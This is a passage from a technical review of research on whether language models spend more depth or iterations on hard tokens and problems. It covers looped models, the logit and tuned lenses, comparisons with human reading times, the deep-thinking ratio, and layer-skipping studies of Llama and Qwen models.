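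An allocator also has to look further ahead than the next layer. The rule given earlier, to run another layer as long as ℓ(d) − ℓ(d + 1) exceeds its price c, assumes that each layer helps less than the one before. On a chain of facts, the first hop may hardly improve the prediction until the second hop uses its result. Suppose the loss is 2.1 nats after two iterations, 2.0 after three and 0.1 after four, and each iteration costs 0.2. The rule stops after two iterations because the third gains only 0.1. Running two more would gain 2.0 for a price of 0.4. A better rule continues from depth d if there is some later depth d′ for which

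ℓ(d) − ℓ(d′) > c(d′ − d).

This is harder to apply because the model must anticipate an improvement that its intermediate predictions do not yet show.

These measures count only the token's own loss. Computation at one token can also help predict later ones, so a complete measure would add the change in the later tokens' losses. The gain from computation at an easy "the" could then be larger than the improvement in predicting "the" itself.

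### Hard tasks consist mostly of easy tokens

A label such as "contest mathematics" applies to a whole problem, but most tokens in a solution repeat notation, finish a phrase or follow from the previous line. The label is therefore a poor guide to how much any one token would gain from more computation.

The clearest measurement comes from *Learning from Recurrence* (Chen, Elsdon and Goksen, 2026), which converted a language model with about a billion parameters into a looped model that applies four of its middle layers repeatedly. The paper read out the model's prediction after each iteration while the model wrote solutions to 7,473 school mathematics problems at four iterations per token. The top token was the same after all four iterations at 95.6 percent of the 715,596 positions, so it changed at only about four of the roughly 96 tokens in an average solution. When the final top token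 differed from the one after the first iteration, it had already been among the first iteration's top five 99.4 percent of the time.

Yet accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of the same type of problem, rose from 40.86 percent with one iteration to 56.18 percent with four. Changing a few tokens was apparently enough to alter many answers, which fits Kaplan's explanation of why early exits ruined so many arithmetic answers. The readouts probably understate how often a model running only one iteration would choose different tokens, because each readout came from a run in which all earlier tokens had received four iterations.

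This also makes average loss less useful. Wu and colleagues found a small average gain from running eight iterations instead of three, which could mean that no token gains much or that a few gain a lot. A token can also matter far more to the final answer than its loss suggests, because everything the model writes afterwards builds on it.

*LoopCD* (2026) sorts the tokens in reasoning texts into hard and easy, and associates the hard ones with unstable predictions across iterations. Hard tokens made up 6,244 of the 58,447 generated tokens, or about 11 percent, and were more common in failed solutions. The paper's method adjusts each prediction by contrasting it with one from an early iteration. This changed the model's choice at 8.78 percent of hard tokens and 0.82 percent of easy ones. Easy tokens still accounted for roughly 430 of the 980 or so changes because there were far more of them.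 Hard tokens may be where solutions go wrong, or the model may become less stable after it makes a mistake.

Papers sometimes measure the difficulty of tasks and then draw conclusions about the difficulty of tokens. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) tested models on requests to use software tools. For two of the models, extra depth stopped helping sooner on simple requests than on requests that needed several calls. The paper then used the trained exit gate of Ouro, a looped model, to decide when to stop iterating on each token. On one benchmark, the larger Ouro model matched its score at four fixed iterations while using fewer iterations per token. The paper describes this as allocating computation "by token difficulty", but it ranked the difficulty of requests, not tokens. Also, if running fewer iterations barely lowers the model's score, stopping tokens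 early at random might have saved some iterations too.

### Comparisons with human readers

Human difficulty has the practical advantage that psychologists can measure it word by word. Eye-tracking studies record how long readers look at each word, and self-paced reading studies record how long they wait before pressing a key to see the next one. According to surprisal theory, the effort needed to process a word grows with its surprisal. Surprisal from language models predicts reading times well on ordinary text.

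Surprisal predicts reading difficulty much less well for garden-path sentences such as "The old man the boat", where readers first take "man" for a noun and have to start again. Yoshida, Isono and colleagues, in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, note that the surprisal of recent models severely underestimates the difficulty people have with such sentences. They found that a neural language model's surprisal can account for this difficulty, so the shortfall may lie in how existing models predict words. Models also do poorly on these sentences. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, in *Comparing human and language models sentence processing difficulties on complex structures*, found that GPT-5, an older OpenAI model, scored 46.8 percent on garden-path sentences and 93.7 percent on the other difficult structures they tested. The order of structures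 by difficulty was closer to the order for people in larger models.

In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) asked whether the order of a model's layers matches the stages of human reading. They computed surprisal from every layer of 21 models and tested how much it improved predictions of human data. On one collection of stories, surprisal from the first fifth of the layers improved the prediction of self-paced reading times by 23.6 on the paper's scale, compared with 7.1 for the last fifth. On a slower task using the same stories, in which people choose between two possible next words, the improvement was 1.6 for the first fifth and 31.8 for the last. Results for a brain signal linked to the processing of meaning were less uniform.

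*Probing for Reading Times* (Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues, 2026), a study of five languages, also found that early layers predict early eye movements. Plain surprisal still predicted total reading time better, and the best predictor varied strongly with the language and the measure. Both studies match whole layers to whole kinds of measurement, so they don't show whether a word that takes people longer to process also needs more layers.

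Hu and colleagues compared individual items by a model's "time to decision", the layer from which it consistently prefers the correct answer to the competing one. This layer was generally later for questions with a tempting wrong answer. Adding time to decision and other measures of how predictions change across layers to measures from the final layer often improved predictions of people's accuracy and response times. The items were mostly questions with a known correct answer, such as those about capitals, animal categories and logical arguments, so the result may not extend to ordinary text.

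Mamba, a different kind of model, has a more literal counterpart to processing time. It carries a running state along the text, and each of its layers sets a "timestep" for every word, conceptually the time over which the state changes. *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times* (Yamamoto, Isono et al., 2026) found that the timestep predicts human reading times even after accounting for GPT-2's surprisal. But Mamba does the same arithmetic for every word, so a longer timestep doesn't mean more computation.

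The most direct test on natural text comes from Riccio and Maturo, who asked whether readers slow down on words that a model resolves late. They used an improved logit lens, with a trained correction for each layer, to find the surprisal sᵢ of a word after each layer i of n. Their "resolution depth" is the average position at which the surprisal changes, weighted by the size of each change:

D = Σ vᵢ |sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁| / Σ |sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁|, with vᵢ = (i − ½)/n.

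Suppose one word's surprisal in a four-layer model goes 8, 4, 2, 2, 2 from the input to the last layer, and another's goes 8, 8, 8, 4, 2. Both end at 2, but D is 0.21 for the first word and 0.71 for the second.

Across 81,957 words from eight English collections and ten models, people read words with a higher D more slowly than equally surprising words with a lower D, and were also slower on the next word. The effect was small. On newspaper articles, with D computed from GPT-2 models, readers took 0.6 to 1.3 percent longer to move past a word for each standard deviation increase in D. D improved predictions of reading time by about 2 percent as much as surprisal did. It added almost nothing on the largest collection, an Agatha Christie novel, and when Riccio and Maturo treated the eight collections as a sample of all possible texts, the average improvement was no longer statistically distinguishable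 from zero. D does seem to carry some signal, because the improvement disappeared when they shuffled the order of the layers, and untrained networks did not produce it.

Among words with similar surprisal, those resolved late tended to be shorter and more frequent, and were more often function words such as "and", "in" and "to", so most people would not call them difficult. Riccio and Maturo suggest that the nearby words allow several possibilities for these words, and the wider context narrows them down. They suggest that people may be slower on these words because they take more computation to predict, in people as in models, or that the way surprisal changes across the layers may give a better estimate of the probabilities that human readers use. An experiment that varied the computation a word needs while keeping its probability fixed could distinguish between these explanations.

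Riccio and Maturo also tried simpler measures of when a prediction settles. One was the depth from which the model's top prediction stays the same, and another was the depth after which the surprisal stays close to its final value. Neither measure on its own improved the prediction of reading times.

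## The layer at which a prediction settles

The idea that easy inputs settle early has a longer record in image classifiers than in language models. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* finds an image's prediction depth as follows:

1. After each layer, find the 30 training images whose internal states at that layer are closest to the state of the image in question.
2. Let those 30 images vote on its class.
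3. Take the first layer from which this vote, and the vote at every later layer, matches the network's final answer.

Defining difficulty by this depth would be circular, but the depth agreed with several measures that don't involve layers. The researchers tested three kinds of network on four collections of images. Mean depth was lowest for pictures of clothing, higher for house numbers, and highest for a collection with 100 kinds of object, roughly the order a person would expect. They also trained 250 copies of a network on different random subsets of the images. Nearly all copies gave the same answer for images with a low depth, and that answer was more often right. The networks had learned these images earlier in training and were more confident about them. The correlation between an image's average depth and the gap between its two highest class scores was −0.70.

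The layer at which a prediction settled did not always reflect the image's difficulty. Predictions for mislabelled or misleading images could settle early on the wrong class. In one group of 100 images whose predictions settled late, the vote at layer 4 was right 98 percent of the time and the full network only 25 percent, so the later layers mostly replaced right answers with wrong ones. The settling layer also depended on training. When the researchers used a loss that does not reward confidence, along with a gentler training procedure, the average gap between the top two scores fell from about 16 to 0.0002, and the network separated its training images into classes only in its last layers.

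The researchers expected their results to hold for other tasks but did not test this. Language models are a harder case because they choose among tens of thousands of tokens, and because researchers usually read their middle layers through an output matrix trained only on final-layer states.

### Errors in reading the middle layers

The logit lens works only if the middle layers store information in the coordinates that the output matrix uses, and in many models they don't. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports that in BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. It also reports that on a test passage, the readouts from GPT-Neo 2.7B made no sense before layer 21.

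Even readouts that make sense can be biased. Averaged over many texts, an unbiased readout would give each token about the same probability as the final layer does. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the readout's average diverged from the final layer's by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the average final predictions of the 160-million-parameter and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models diverge by only 0.0068 bits.

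A prediction may therefore seem to settle late because the lens cannot decode it in earlier layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, notes that when a model continues a complex pattern from earlier in the text, the readouts may stay flat through the middle layers and converge only in the last few. The model may have computed the continuation in an earlier layer and stored it in another form.

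The tuned lens adds a correction for each layer:

p̃ₗ = softmax(W N(Aₗhₗ + bₗ)),

where the matrix Aₗ translates the state into the final layer's coordinates and the vector bₗ shifts it. If Aₗ leaves the state unchanged and bₗ is zero, the result is the logit lens. Its developers keep the model fixed and choose Aₗ and bₗ to minimise the average divergence KL(p‖p̃ₗ) from the model's own final prediction p. They don't use the true next token as the target, because the correction might then learn things about the text that the model itself does not know.

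The tuned lens had lower perplexity and much less bias than the logit lens. To check whether it relies on the same information as the model, its developers removed one direction at a time from the middle states of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model. The directions that affected the lens's predictions most also tended to affect the model's output most (rank correlation 0.89).

The choice of lens can change the apparent relationship between depth and difficulty. The developers of the tuned lens used 143 saved versions of Pythia 12B to measure a question's difficulty by how late in training the model's answer stopped changing. They compared this with the layer from which the finished model's top answer stopped changing. With the tuned lens, questions learned later also tended to settle at later layers on all 11 multiple-choice tasks, with correlations from 0.16 to 0.66. With the logit lens,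 the correlation was higher on three tasks but negative on two. On a task that asks whether two questions mean the same thing, it was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens.

Later work has found limits to the tuned lens. *LatentLens* (2026) applied it to the tokens that represent parts of an image, in four pairings of a language model with an image encoder. The lens raised the share of interpretable readouts by 1.8 percentage points in one pairing and lowered it in the other three. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studied function vectors, which researchers add to a model's state to make it carry out a task. Its version of the tuned lens only rescales and shifts each coordinate. With either lens, more than 94 percent of the tokens read from the vectors were unrelated to the correct output, so information can affect what a model does without showing up in a readout.

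The tuned lens's fitted correction can also make a prediction seem to settle earlier than it does. Suppose the state at a middle layer encodes "France". If a linear map happens to take countries to their capitals, the lens could return "Paris" before the model has computed it. If the state carries no information about the context, the best the lens can do is return the average final prediction, which ranks the most common tokens first.

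### Frequent words first

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) used the tuned lens to track how predictions change through the layers of GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B as the models continued Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. After the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75 percent of the time, compared with about a third of the time at the last layer. Later layers changed about 80 percent of these early predictions and nearly all early predictions of less common tokens. Gupta and colleagues conclude that models first guess from word frequency and then refine the guess as they take in the context.

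They then found the first layer at which each of the model's final predictions became the top choice. The table gives approximate averages for Pythia 6.9B, which has 32 layers.

| Final prediction | First layer as top choice |
|---|---|
| Determiner, such as "the" | 5 |
| Noun, verb or adjective | 20 |
| Factual answer of one token | 15 |
| First token of a three-token answer | 27 |
| Second token of a three-token answer | 20 |
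| Third token of a three-token answer | 12 |

In Llama 3 8B, predictions settled after about 5 layers for determiners, 20 for one-token answers and 25 for the first token of a longer answer. The prediction read out at layer 10 was almost twice as likely to match the final prediction for function words and punctuation as for nouns, verbs and adjectives.

The pattern in longer answers makes sense because once a model has written "New" in answer to a question about the Statue of Liberty, "York City" is easy to predict. But "York" may also settle early because the layers that ran on "New" had already retrieved the whole name. The number of prompts also differed by position (409 for the first token, 846 for the second and 924 for the third), so part of the difference could come from which facts were included. These figures cover only correct answers. When the models recalled a wrong fact, the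 first token of a multi-token answer no longer took more layers on average than a one-token answer.

A more basic problem is that the gap between function words and content words, 5 layers against 20, may partly measure how common a word is. Suppose the readout after layer 1 were "the" in every context. Every token that ended up as "the" would count as settled at layer 1, although the model had not yet used the context, while "day" would need many layers because it was never the default guess. Gupta and colleagues also recorded the last time each token reached the top and found the same ordering, but this doesn't remove the problem, because a correct default guess can stay at the top through every layer.

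Gupta and colleagues tested whether the tuned lens itself caused the early guesses. They retrained it with the weight of "the" in the loss cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most common early prediction. The lens is therefore unlikely to have predicted "the" simply because it saw the word too often in training. Either the model makes a guess or the lens fills in an average when the state carries little information, and this test can't distinguish the two. With the logit lens, tokens outside the thousand most common dominated the early readouts of the same models, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to that lens's inability to decode early states.

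Their results on fixed-choice tasks depend less on a lens. When the models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, or labelled reviews as positive or negative, the valid options rose to the top of the readouts during the first half of the layers, and the later layers determined the choice among them. To check this, the researchers copied the state at the answer position from a review task into a run on an MMLU question. The model still answered with a letter from A to D if they copied the state at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" if they copied it at a later one. The layer where the answer switched matched the tuned lens's estimate in three of the four models. In Llama 3 8B the estimate came too late, because words that were not valid options, such as "neutral", stayed among the top choices.

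The copying experiment is good evidence that a model narrows down the form of an answer before selecting the answer itself. Gupta and colleagues describe this as using more depth for more complex work, but both stages occur within the same prediction, and the experiment doesn't compare easy MMLU questions with hard ones.

### The deep-thinking ratio

Chen and colleagues go further and use settling depth to score whole answers. They call a token a deep-thinking token if its settling depth, with their threshold of 0.5, lies at or beyond 85 percent of the network's depth, which means layer 31 or later in a 36-layer model. The deep-thinking ratio of an answer is the share of its tokens that meet this condition:

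ratio = (1/T) · #{t : cₜ ≥ ⌈0.85 L⌉},

where T is the number of tokens in the answer, cₜ is the settling depth of token t and L is the number of layers.

A heatmap of one answer from GPT-OSS-120B shows why they expect the ratio to reflect thinking. Words such as "and" and "is" settled in relatively early layers, while tokens that followed "+" or "=" settled in late ones. The answer "13" settled late the first time and earlier when the model repeated it.

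The main experiment tested eight model variants. Six were GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, each set to low, medium or high reasoning effort, and the other two were a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model and Qwen3-30B-Thinking. Each variant answered every question in four benchmarks 25 times: the AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 mathematics competitions, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For each of the 32 pairs of variant and benchmark, the researchers sorted the answers by ratio into five equal groups and calculated the correlation between the groups' ratios and their accuracy.

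The correlations averaged 0.687. The best baseline, self-certainty, averaged 0.605. It measures how far the model's predictions are from giving every token the same probability. Answer length averaged −0.594, so longer answers tended to be worse.

Chen and colleagues also used the ratio to choose among answers. They generated 48 answers to each question, kept the half with the highest ratio over the first 50 tokens, and took a majority vote. On AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort scored 94.7 percent this way, compared with 92.7 percent for a vote over all 48, and generated about half as many tokens. The gain is less than one question on a 30-question exam, but the method matched or beat the full vote on all four benchmarks, so the ratio probably carries some information about which answers are good.

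### Does the ratio measure difficulty?

The ratio correlates positively with accuracy in 30 of the 32 combinations. If hard tokens settle late and hard questions contain more of them, the correlation should be negative, because the ratio should be highest on the questions that a model most often gets wrong. Chen and colleagues interpret the ratio as effort, which could raise accuracy on a question of any difficulty. But each group mixes answers to different questions, so a group with a high ratio may contain better attempts at the same questions, or more answers to easy questions. Comparing the ratio across questions of known difficulty, and then across attempts at the same question, would distinguish these two explanations.

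The model's reasoning setting also makes the ratio harder to interpret. When the instructions asked for more reasoning, GPT-OSS-120B had a lower ratio but higher accuracy. Chen and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning may spread the work over more tokens, so each token needs less revision. They warn that the ratio may not be comparable across models or modes.

The paper's own example shows the effect of length. GPT-OSS-120B answered a geometry problem wrongly in 27,724 tokens, of which 13.9 percent (about 3,850) were deep-thinking tokens, and correctly in 3,725 tokens, of which 19.0 percent (about 710) were. If each deep-thinking token reflects extra effort, the model put more than five times as much extra effort into the wrong answer. Choosing answers from their first 50 tokens raises a similar question, because answers in this experiment averaged about 6,400 tokens and the first 50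 usually only restate the problem.

The correlations are also imprecise because each one comes from five points. For a correlation r over n points, the usual confidence interval uses the transformation

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)),

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). For r = 0.83 and n = 5, z is 1.19 and the standard error is 0.71. The 95 percent interval for z runs from −0.20 to 2.57, which corresponds to a correlation between −0.20 and 0.99. The 0.83 that Chen and colleagues report for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort is an average over four benchmarks. If the benchmarks were independent, the interval would narrow to about 0.5 to 0.96. These intervals are rough, since the five groups are averages over many answers and not random observations.

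Grouping also makes a weak relationship look strong. Suppose accuracy rises steadily from 70 percent in the group with the lowest ratio to 80 percent in the group with the highest. The correlation across the five groups is 1.0, but the correlation between group and correctness across individual answers is only about 0.08, because most answers in every group are right.

The ratio's advantage over self-certainty depends on two of the 32 combinations. For DeepSeek-R1-70B on GPQA-Diamond, the correlations were 0.885 for the ratio and −0.532 for self-certainty. For GPT-OSS-20B at low effort on HMMT 2025, they were 0.689 and −0.489. Without these two, the averages are 0.681 for the ratio and 0.680 for self-certainty. Dropping the two combinations that favour the ratio most is a harsh test, but an average difference of 0.08 that disappears without them is weak evidence that the ratio is the better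 signal. The ratio had the higher correlation in 20 of the 32 combinations.

### What the threshold counts as settled

Chen and colleagues describe their criterion as a strict notion of settling because they take the smallest distance seen so far at each layer and find where it first reaches 0.5. But this is always the layer where the distance itself first reaches 0.5, even if it rises again later. In the ten-layer example above, a threshold of 0.2 gives a settling depth of 4, although the distance rises above 0.2 at layer 5 and stays below it only from layer 6.

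Real models also lose correct predictions in later layers. *Darkness Visible* (2026) used the tuned lens to read the predictions at each layer of a 12-layer language model on 204,800 tokens. The top prediction was correct at some layer for 47 percent of the tokens, but at the last layer for only 39 percent. So about one in six of the tokens predicted correctly at some layer were predicted wrongly at the last.

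Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026), in *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning*, kept the thresholds of 0.5 and 85 percent but required the distance to stay below 0.5 at every later layer. They also applied the model's final normalisation to each state before reading it, a step that Chen and colleagues' formula leaves out. They found that deep-thinking tokens were too common for the measure to be useful on its own. In three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, between 63 and 94 percent of the tokens with the strongest statistical link to the correct answer were also deep-thinking tokens. Yauw and colleagues take this as evidence that important tokens need more computation. But if most tokens are deep-thinking tokens, most of any random selection would be too, so these figures mean little without the share for all tokens.

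The 0.5 threshold also works differently for confident and uncertain predictions. Suppose an early readout gives a token no probability, and the final prediction gives it a probability a and divides the rest in the same proportions as the readout. If a is 0.9, the distance is 0.76 and the token has not settled. If a is 0.5, the distance is 0.31, so the token counts as settled before the readout gives it any probability. When the final prediction is certain, the distance falls below 0.5 once the readout gives the predicted token about 30 percent, even if it gives another token 70 percent.

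Confident predictions may therefore settle later simply because they are further from a vague early readout. Confident answers also tend to be right, so the deep-thinking ratio may partly measure confidence. This would explain why it performs about as well as self-certainty on most of the combinations.

The correlation with accuracy also depends on the choice of distance. When Chen and colleagues replaced the Jensen–Shannon divergence with the Kullback–Leibler divergence on AIME 2025, the correlation for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort changed from 0.87 to −0.70, which they attribute to numerical instability. Unlike the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the Kullback–Leibler divergence has no upper limit, so a threshold of 0.5 is not the same criterion for both. They chose the 0.5 threshold by comparing settings on GPQA-Diamond, one of the four benchmarks, where a threshold of 0.25 gave a weaker relationship.

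### The same text can settle at different depths

Settling depth can change while the text stays the same. *The Convergence Gap* (Zhou, 2026) compared six base models, each with a version that its developer had trained further to follow instructions. Late in the network, the instruction-tuned versions stayed further from their own final predictions than the base models did.

Zhou first checked whether differences in confidence explained this by comparing tokens on which the two versions had similar final confidence, entropy and margin between the top two choices. The average divergence in the late layers was still higher in the instruction-tuned models, by 0.425 nats with the logit lens and 0.762 with the tuned lens. Zhou then used two measures that do not refer to the final prediction. Instruction-tuned models had more movement from one layer to the next, and their top choice changed 0.203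 more times on average in the remaining layers. The direction of the result is therefore robust, but its size depends on the lens.

Zhou had the instruction-tuned models write answers and then ran the same tokens through both versions, to rule out differences in the text. The late divergence was 1.181 nats higher in the instruction-tuned models when the text had its usual chat formatting, and 0.549 nats higher without it. The words and the task were the same, so neither the extra training nor the formatting had made the text harder in any ordinary sense.

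Zhou swapped the feed-forward parts of the late layers between the base and instruction-tuned models, and the late divergence changed as expected. It rose by 0.34 nats when the base models received the instruction-tuned parts and fell by 0.51 nats in the reverse swap. Random changes of matching size raised it by 0.003, compared with 0.327 for the real swap in the same test. In Gemma, where the effect was largest, judges preferred the original instruction-tuned model to the version with the late swap in about 95 percent of comparisons on prompts that tested its manner as an assistant. The swap had little effect on accuracy on multiple-choice questions. At least in this model, some of the late computation may serve style and format, which a measure of difficulty would not capture.

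The middle layers may also hold words other than predictions for the next token. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change in a middle state would change the model's final states at the current and later positions, averaged over a thousand texts. The lens uses this average in place of the remaining layers, so its readout lists words the model is disposed to write now or later. The readouts are noisy in about the first third of the network. A follow-up post, *r lens making j lens more faithful on early layers*, proposes a correction that makes the early readouts less incoherent, and its advantage grows with model size.

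In one demonstration, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, to count to five and introspect deeply. The model wrote only the numbers. In the middle layers, the lens returned words such as "thoughts", "consciousness" and "halfway", and the next number replaced them only in the final few layers. The next number in a count to five is among the easiest tokens to predict, but by these readouts the prediction would settle near the top of the network.

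## Whether harder problems use more layers in ordinary language models

The layer at which a prediction settles depends on the lens, the threshold and the formatting of the text. A more direct test is to give a model easy and hard problems and compare which layers matter for each. Three studies have done this with ordinary transformers. Csordás and colleagues found no sign that harder problems use more layers, and neither did Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*. Curth and colleagues found some evidence that harder problems do use more layers, mostly in models they had trained further on the task.

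| | Csordás and colleagues | Hu, Zhou and Zhang | Curth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, 8 to 70 billion parameters | Twelve versions of Qwen 2.5, 1.5 to 32 billion | 29 pretrained models, up to 14 billion; GPT-2 and Pythia after further training |
| Easy and hard | MATH levels; two to four hops in MQuAKE | Three benchmarks | Two to ten hops in a family story |
| Answers | Many tokens | Many tokens | One token |
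| Measure of depth | Effect of skipping layers on later tokens | Direction of layer updates; logit lens | Logit lens; patching |
| Result | No rise | No consistent change | Some rise, clearest after full fine-tuning |

### Skipping layers on easy and hard questions

Csordás and colleagues reasoned that a problem with more dependent steps should use more layers, because each step needs the result of the one before. They tested this on MATH, a set of mathematics problems sorted into five difficulty levels, and on MQuAKE, a set of questions that each chain two to four facts. They drew 20 random examples for each difficulty level and each number of facts.

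They condensed the results of the layer-skipping experiment described earlier into a depth score. They skipped one layer s at a time at the positions up to some point in the answer and recorded the largest relative change in what each higher layer added at later positions. The importance of layer s, written eₛ, is the average of these changes over the higher layers. The depth score is the average layer number, weighted by these importances. In a four-layer model with importances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the score is 2.0. If all four layers were equally important, it would be 2.5.

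In Llama 3.1 70B, the score did not rise with the difficulty level of the MATH problems or with the number of hops. The same was true of Llama 3.1 8B and three Qwen 3 models.

The depth score can miss some kinds of extra computation. Because the average divides by the sum of the importances, doubling every layer's importance leaves the score unchanged. The score therefore shows where the influential layers are but not how much they do. It also counts only effects on later positions, so it would not change if a model used ten more layers on the last word of a hard question to produce the first token of the answer and no later token drew on that work.

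A second experiment covers part of this gap by testing how long a model goes on using a particular token. The researchers replaced the token's state at one layer with an average state from many other texts and measured how much the answer changed, a method they call residual erasure. If a model computed (4 + 8) × 3 − 5 step by step, it would need the 5 last, so erasing the 5 should still change the answer at layers where erasing the 4 no longer does. In Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, all the tokens of an arithmetic question mattered about equally until the middle of the network, and later steps did not use more depth. The Qwen 3 models used more layers than the Llama models, but the number did not depend on the step either. The results for two-hop questions were less clear.

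Csordás and colleagues conclude that the models use a fixed amount of computation on everything, but acknowledge that they cannot explain how a model solves multi-step problems this way. It may do many of the steps in parallel. The numbers in a long sum, for example, can be added in any order, so if a model used no more layers on longer sums, that would not show that its computation is unaffected by difficulty.

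### From everyday sentences to contest mathematics

Hu, Zhou and Zhang tested four sizes of Qwen 2.5 on three benchmarks of increasing difficulty for people: HellaSwag, in which the model picks a plausible continuation of an everyday description, GSM8K's school mathematics, and AIME 2024. For each size, they tested a base model, a version that follows instructions, and a version distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, meaning it was trained on R1's output.

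They defined effective depth in three ways.

- The update measure compares the direction of each layer's contribution with the direction of the residual stream. A negative similarity means that the layer removes something already in the stream, and a positive one means that it strengthens what is there. Effective depth is the layer where the average similarity changes from negative to positive.
- The divergence measure takes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the logit lens readout and the final prediction. Effective depth is the layer where it falls below half of its largest value.
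- The overlap measure compares the five most probable tokens in the readout with the final five. Effective depth is the first layer where the overlap exceeds 0.3.

The table gives effective depth as a share of the network, averaged over the twelve models.

| Measure | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Divergence | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Overlap | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

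The figure of 0.81 comes from a single odd result. By the divergence measure, the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model had an effective depth of layer 1 on GSM8K, compared with layer 20 on HellaSwag and layer 24 on AIME. Without this model, the averages are 0.87, 0.87 and 0.90. A rule based on half of the maximum can produce such a result when the divergence spikes at the start. If the divergence were 30, 14, 13 and 13 over the first four layers, the rule would return the second layer, even if the readout stayed far from the final prediction for another twenty layers. Hu, Zhou and Zhang acknowledge that their measures, especially the two based on the logit lens, are somewhat unstable.

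Their conclusion that models do not adapt their depth to difficulty is a fair summary of the table, but the individual results are less uniform. By the update measure, effective depth was greater on AIME than on HellaSwag in seven of the twelve models and the same in the other five. This might be a weak effect of difficulty, but that would not explain why all four instruction-following models had a greater effective depth on GSM8K than on the much harder AIME. By the overlap measure, depth rose from HellaSwag to AIME in one model and fell in four. That measure had little room to rise, because it already placed effective depth in the top tenth of most networks on the easiest benchmark.

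HellaSwag contains everyday prose and AIME contains formulas, so the two benchmarks differ in vocabulary, length and style as well as difficulty. These other differences could create an apparent effect of difficulty on layer use or hide a real one.

The comparison with the distilled models is cleaner because each has the same architecture as its base model and both can be tested on the same benchmark. By the update measure, on AIME, the effective depths of the four distilled models were layers 17, 16, 30 and 46, and those of their base models were layers 16, 16, 30 and 46. Hu, Zhou and Zhang infer that the distilled models reason better because they make good use of longer written reasoning, not because they compute more deeply at each token. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) supports this with a different method. It removed layers one at a time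 from Qwen and Llama models and measured accuracy on GSM8K and on 500 problems from MATH. The layers that mattered most were the same before and after instruction tuning, distillation and reinforcement learning, and largely the same for problems of every difficulty.

### The same computation in smaller steps

Larger models usually have more layers, and these could be where the hardest problems get solved. To test whether a deeper model does anything that a shallower one does not, Csordás and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, with Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. For every pair of layers, one from each model, they trained a linear map M to predict the larger model's state from the smaller model's, and measured the error relative to the size of the state:

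‖h_large − M h_small‖ / ‖h_large‖.

Each layer of the larger model was best predicted by the layer at the same relative depth in the smaller one, so the middle of one network corresponded to the middle of the other. If the larger model had done the same work as the smaller one in its first 28 layers and something new in the other 20, its upper layers should have been hard to predict from any layer of the smaller model. The researchers conclude that the larger model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers, with a smaller step at each.

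Hu, Zhou and Zhang's measurements roughly agree. On AIME, the update measure put the effective depth at layer 16 in the smallest base model and layer 46 in the largest, or 61 and 73 percent of the network. The largest model therefore uses more layers mostly because it has more, although it also uses a somewhat larger share of them.

The linear maps are weaker evidence than the neat pattern suggests. Csordás and colleagues tested only one pair of models, because training the maps took 80 GPU-days. Even the best match leaves some error, and any new computation in the larger model would be part of that error. Extra layers do seem to help. Among 132 base models on a public leaderboard, those with more layers scored higher, even after the researchers accounted for network width.

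### Family stories with a one-token answer

Curth and colleagues wanted to control the difficulty of a task and know where the computation happened, so they generated family stories with no distracting details. In one two-hop story, John is Michael's son and Elizabeth is John's sister, and the model has to complete a final sentence about what Elizabeth is to Michael. The answer is "daughter". The stories had between two and ten hops, with 100 stories for each number. Each of the fourteen possible answers was a single token, so the researchers could study one forward pass at one position.

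They first read the state at the last position with the logit lens. In four of the larger models (Phi-4-Reasoning, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B), the readouts began to give correct answers several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. In most smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for every chain length and stayed low.

The pattern in the larger models could mean that long chains need more steps in sequence, but a weaker signal could also produce it. Suppose the right answer has to gain four points on its nearest rival to become the top prediction, and it starts gaining at layer 20 on both easy and hard stories. At one point per layer on an easy story, it becomes the top prediction at layer 24. At half a point per layer on a hard story, it gets there at layer 28. The model would have started the same computation at the same layer in both cases, but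 with less certainty about the hard story.

To learn more about how a model gets to the answer, the researchers changed one relation in a story and patched in single states saved from the original run. The recovery score described earlier measures how far each state restores the original answer. At the changed word, the score is 1 at the input and falls as later tokens take up the information. At the last position, it starts close to 0 and reaches 1 at the top of the network.

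In most of the patching experiments, the original stories contained only brothers and sisters. The researchers replaced one sibling with a parent, an uncle or an aunt to change the right answer from "brother" or "sister" to "uncle" or "aunt". They used only about 30 stories for each setting.

In pretrained models, the information left the changed word at earlier layers when the story was longer. It also began to reach the last position earlier, which might leave more layers for refining the answer. In a repeat of the experiment with a wider range of relations, the information still left earlier in longer stories but no longer reached the last position earlier.

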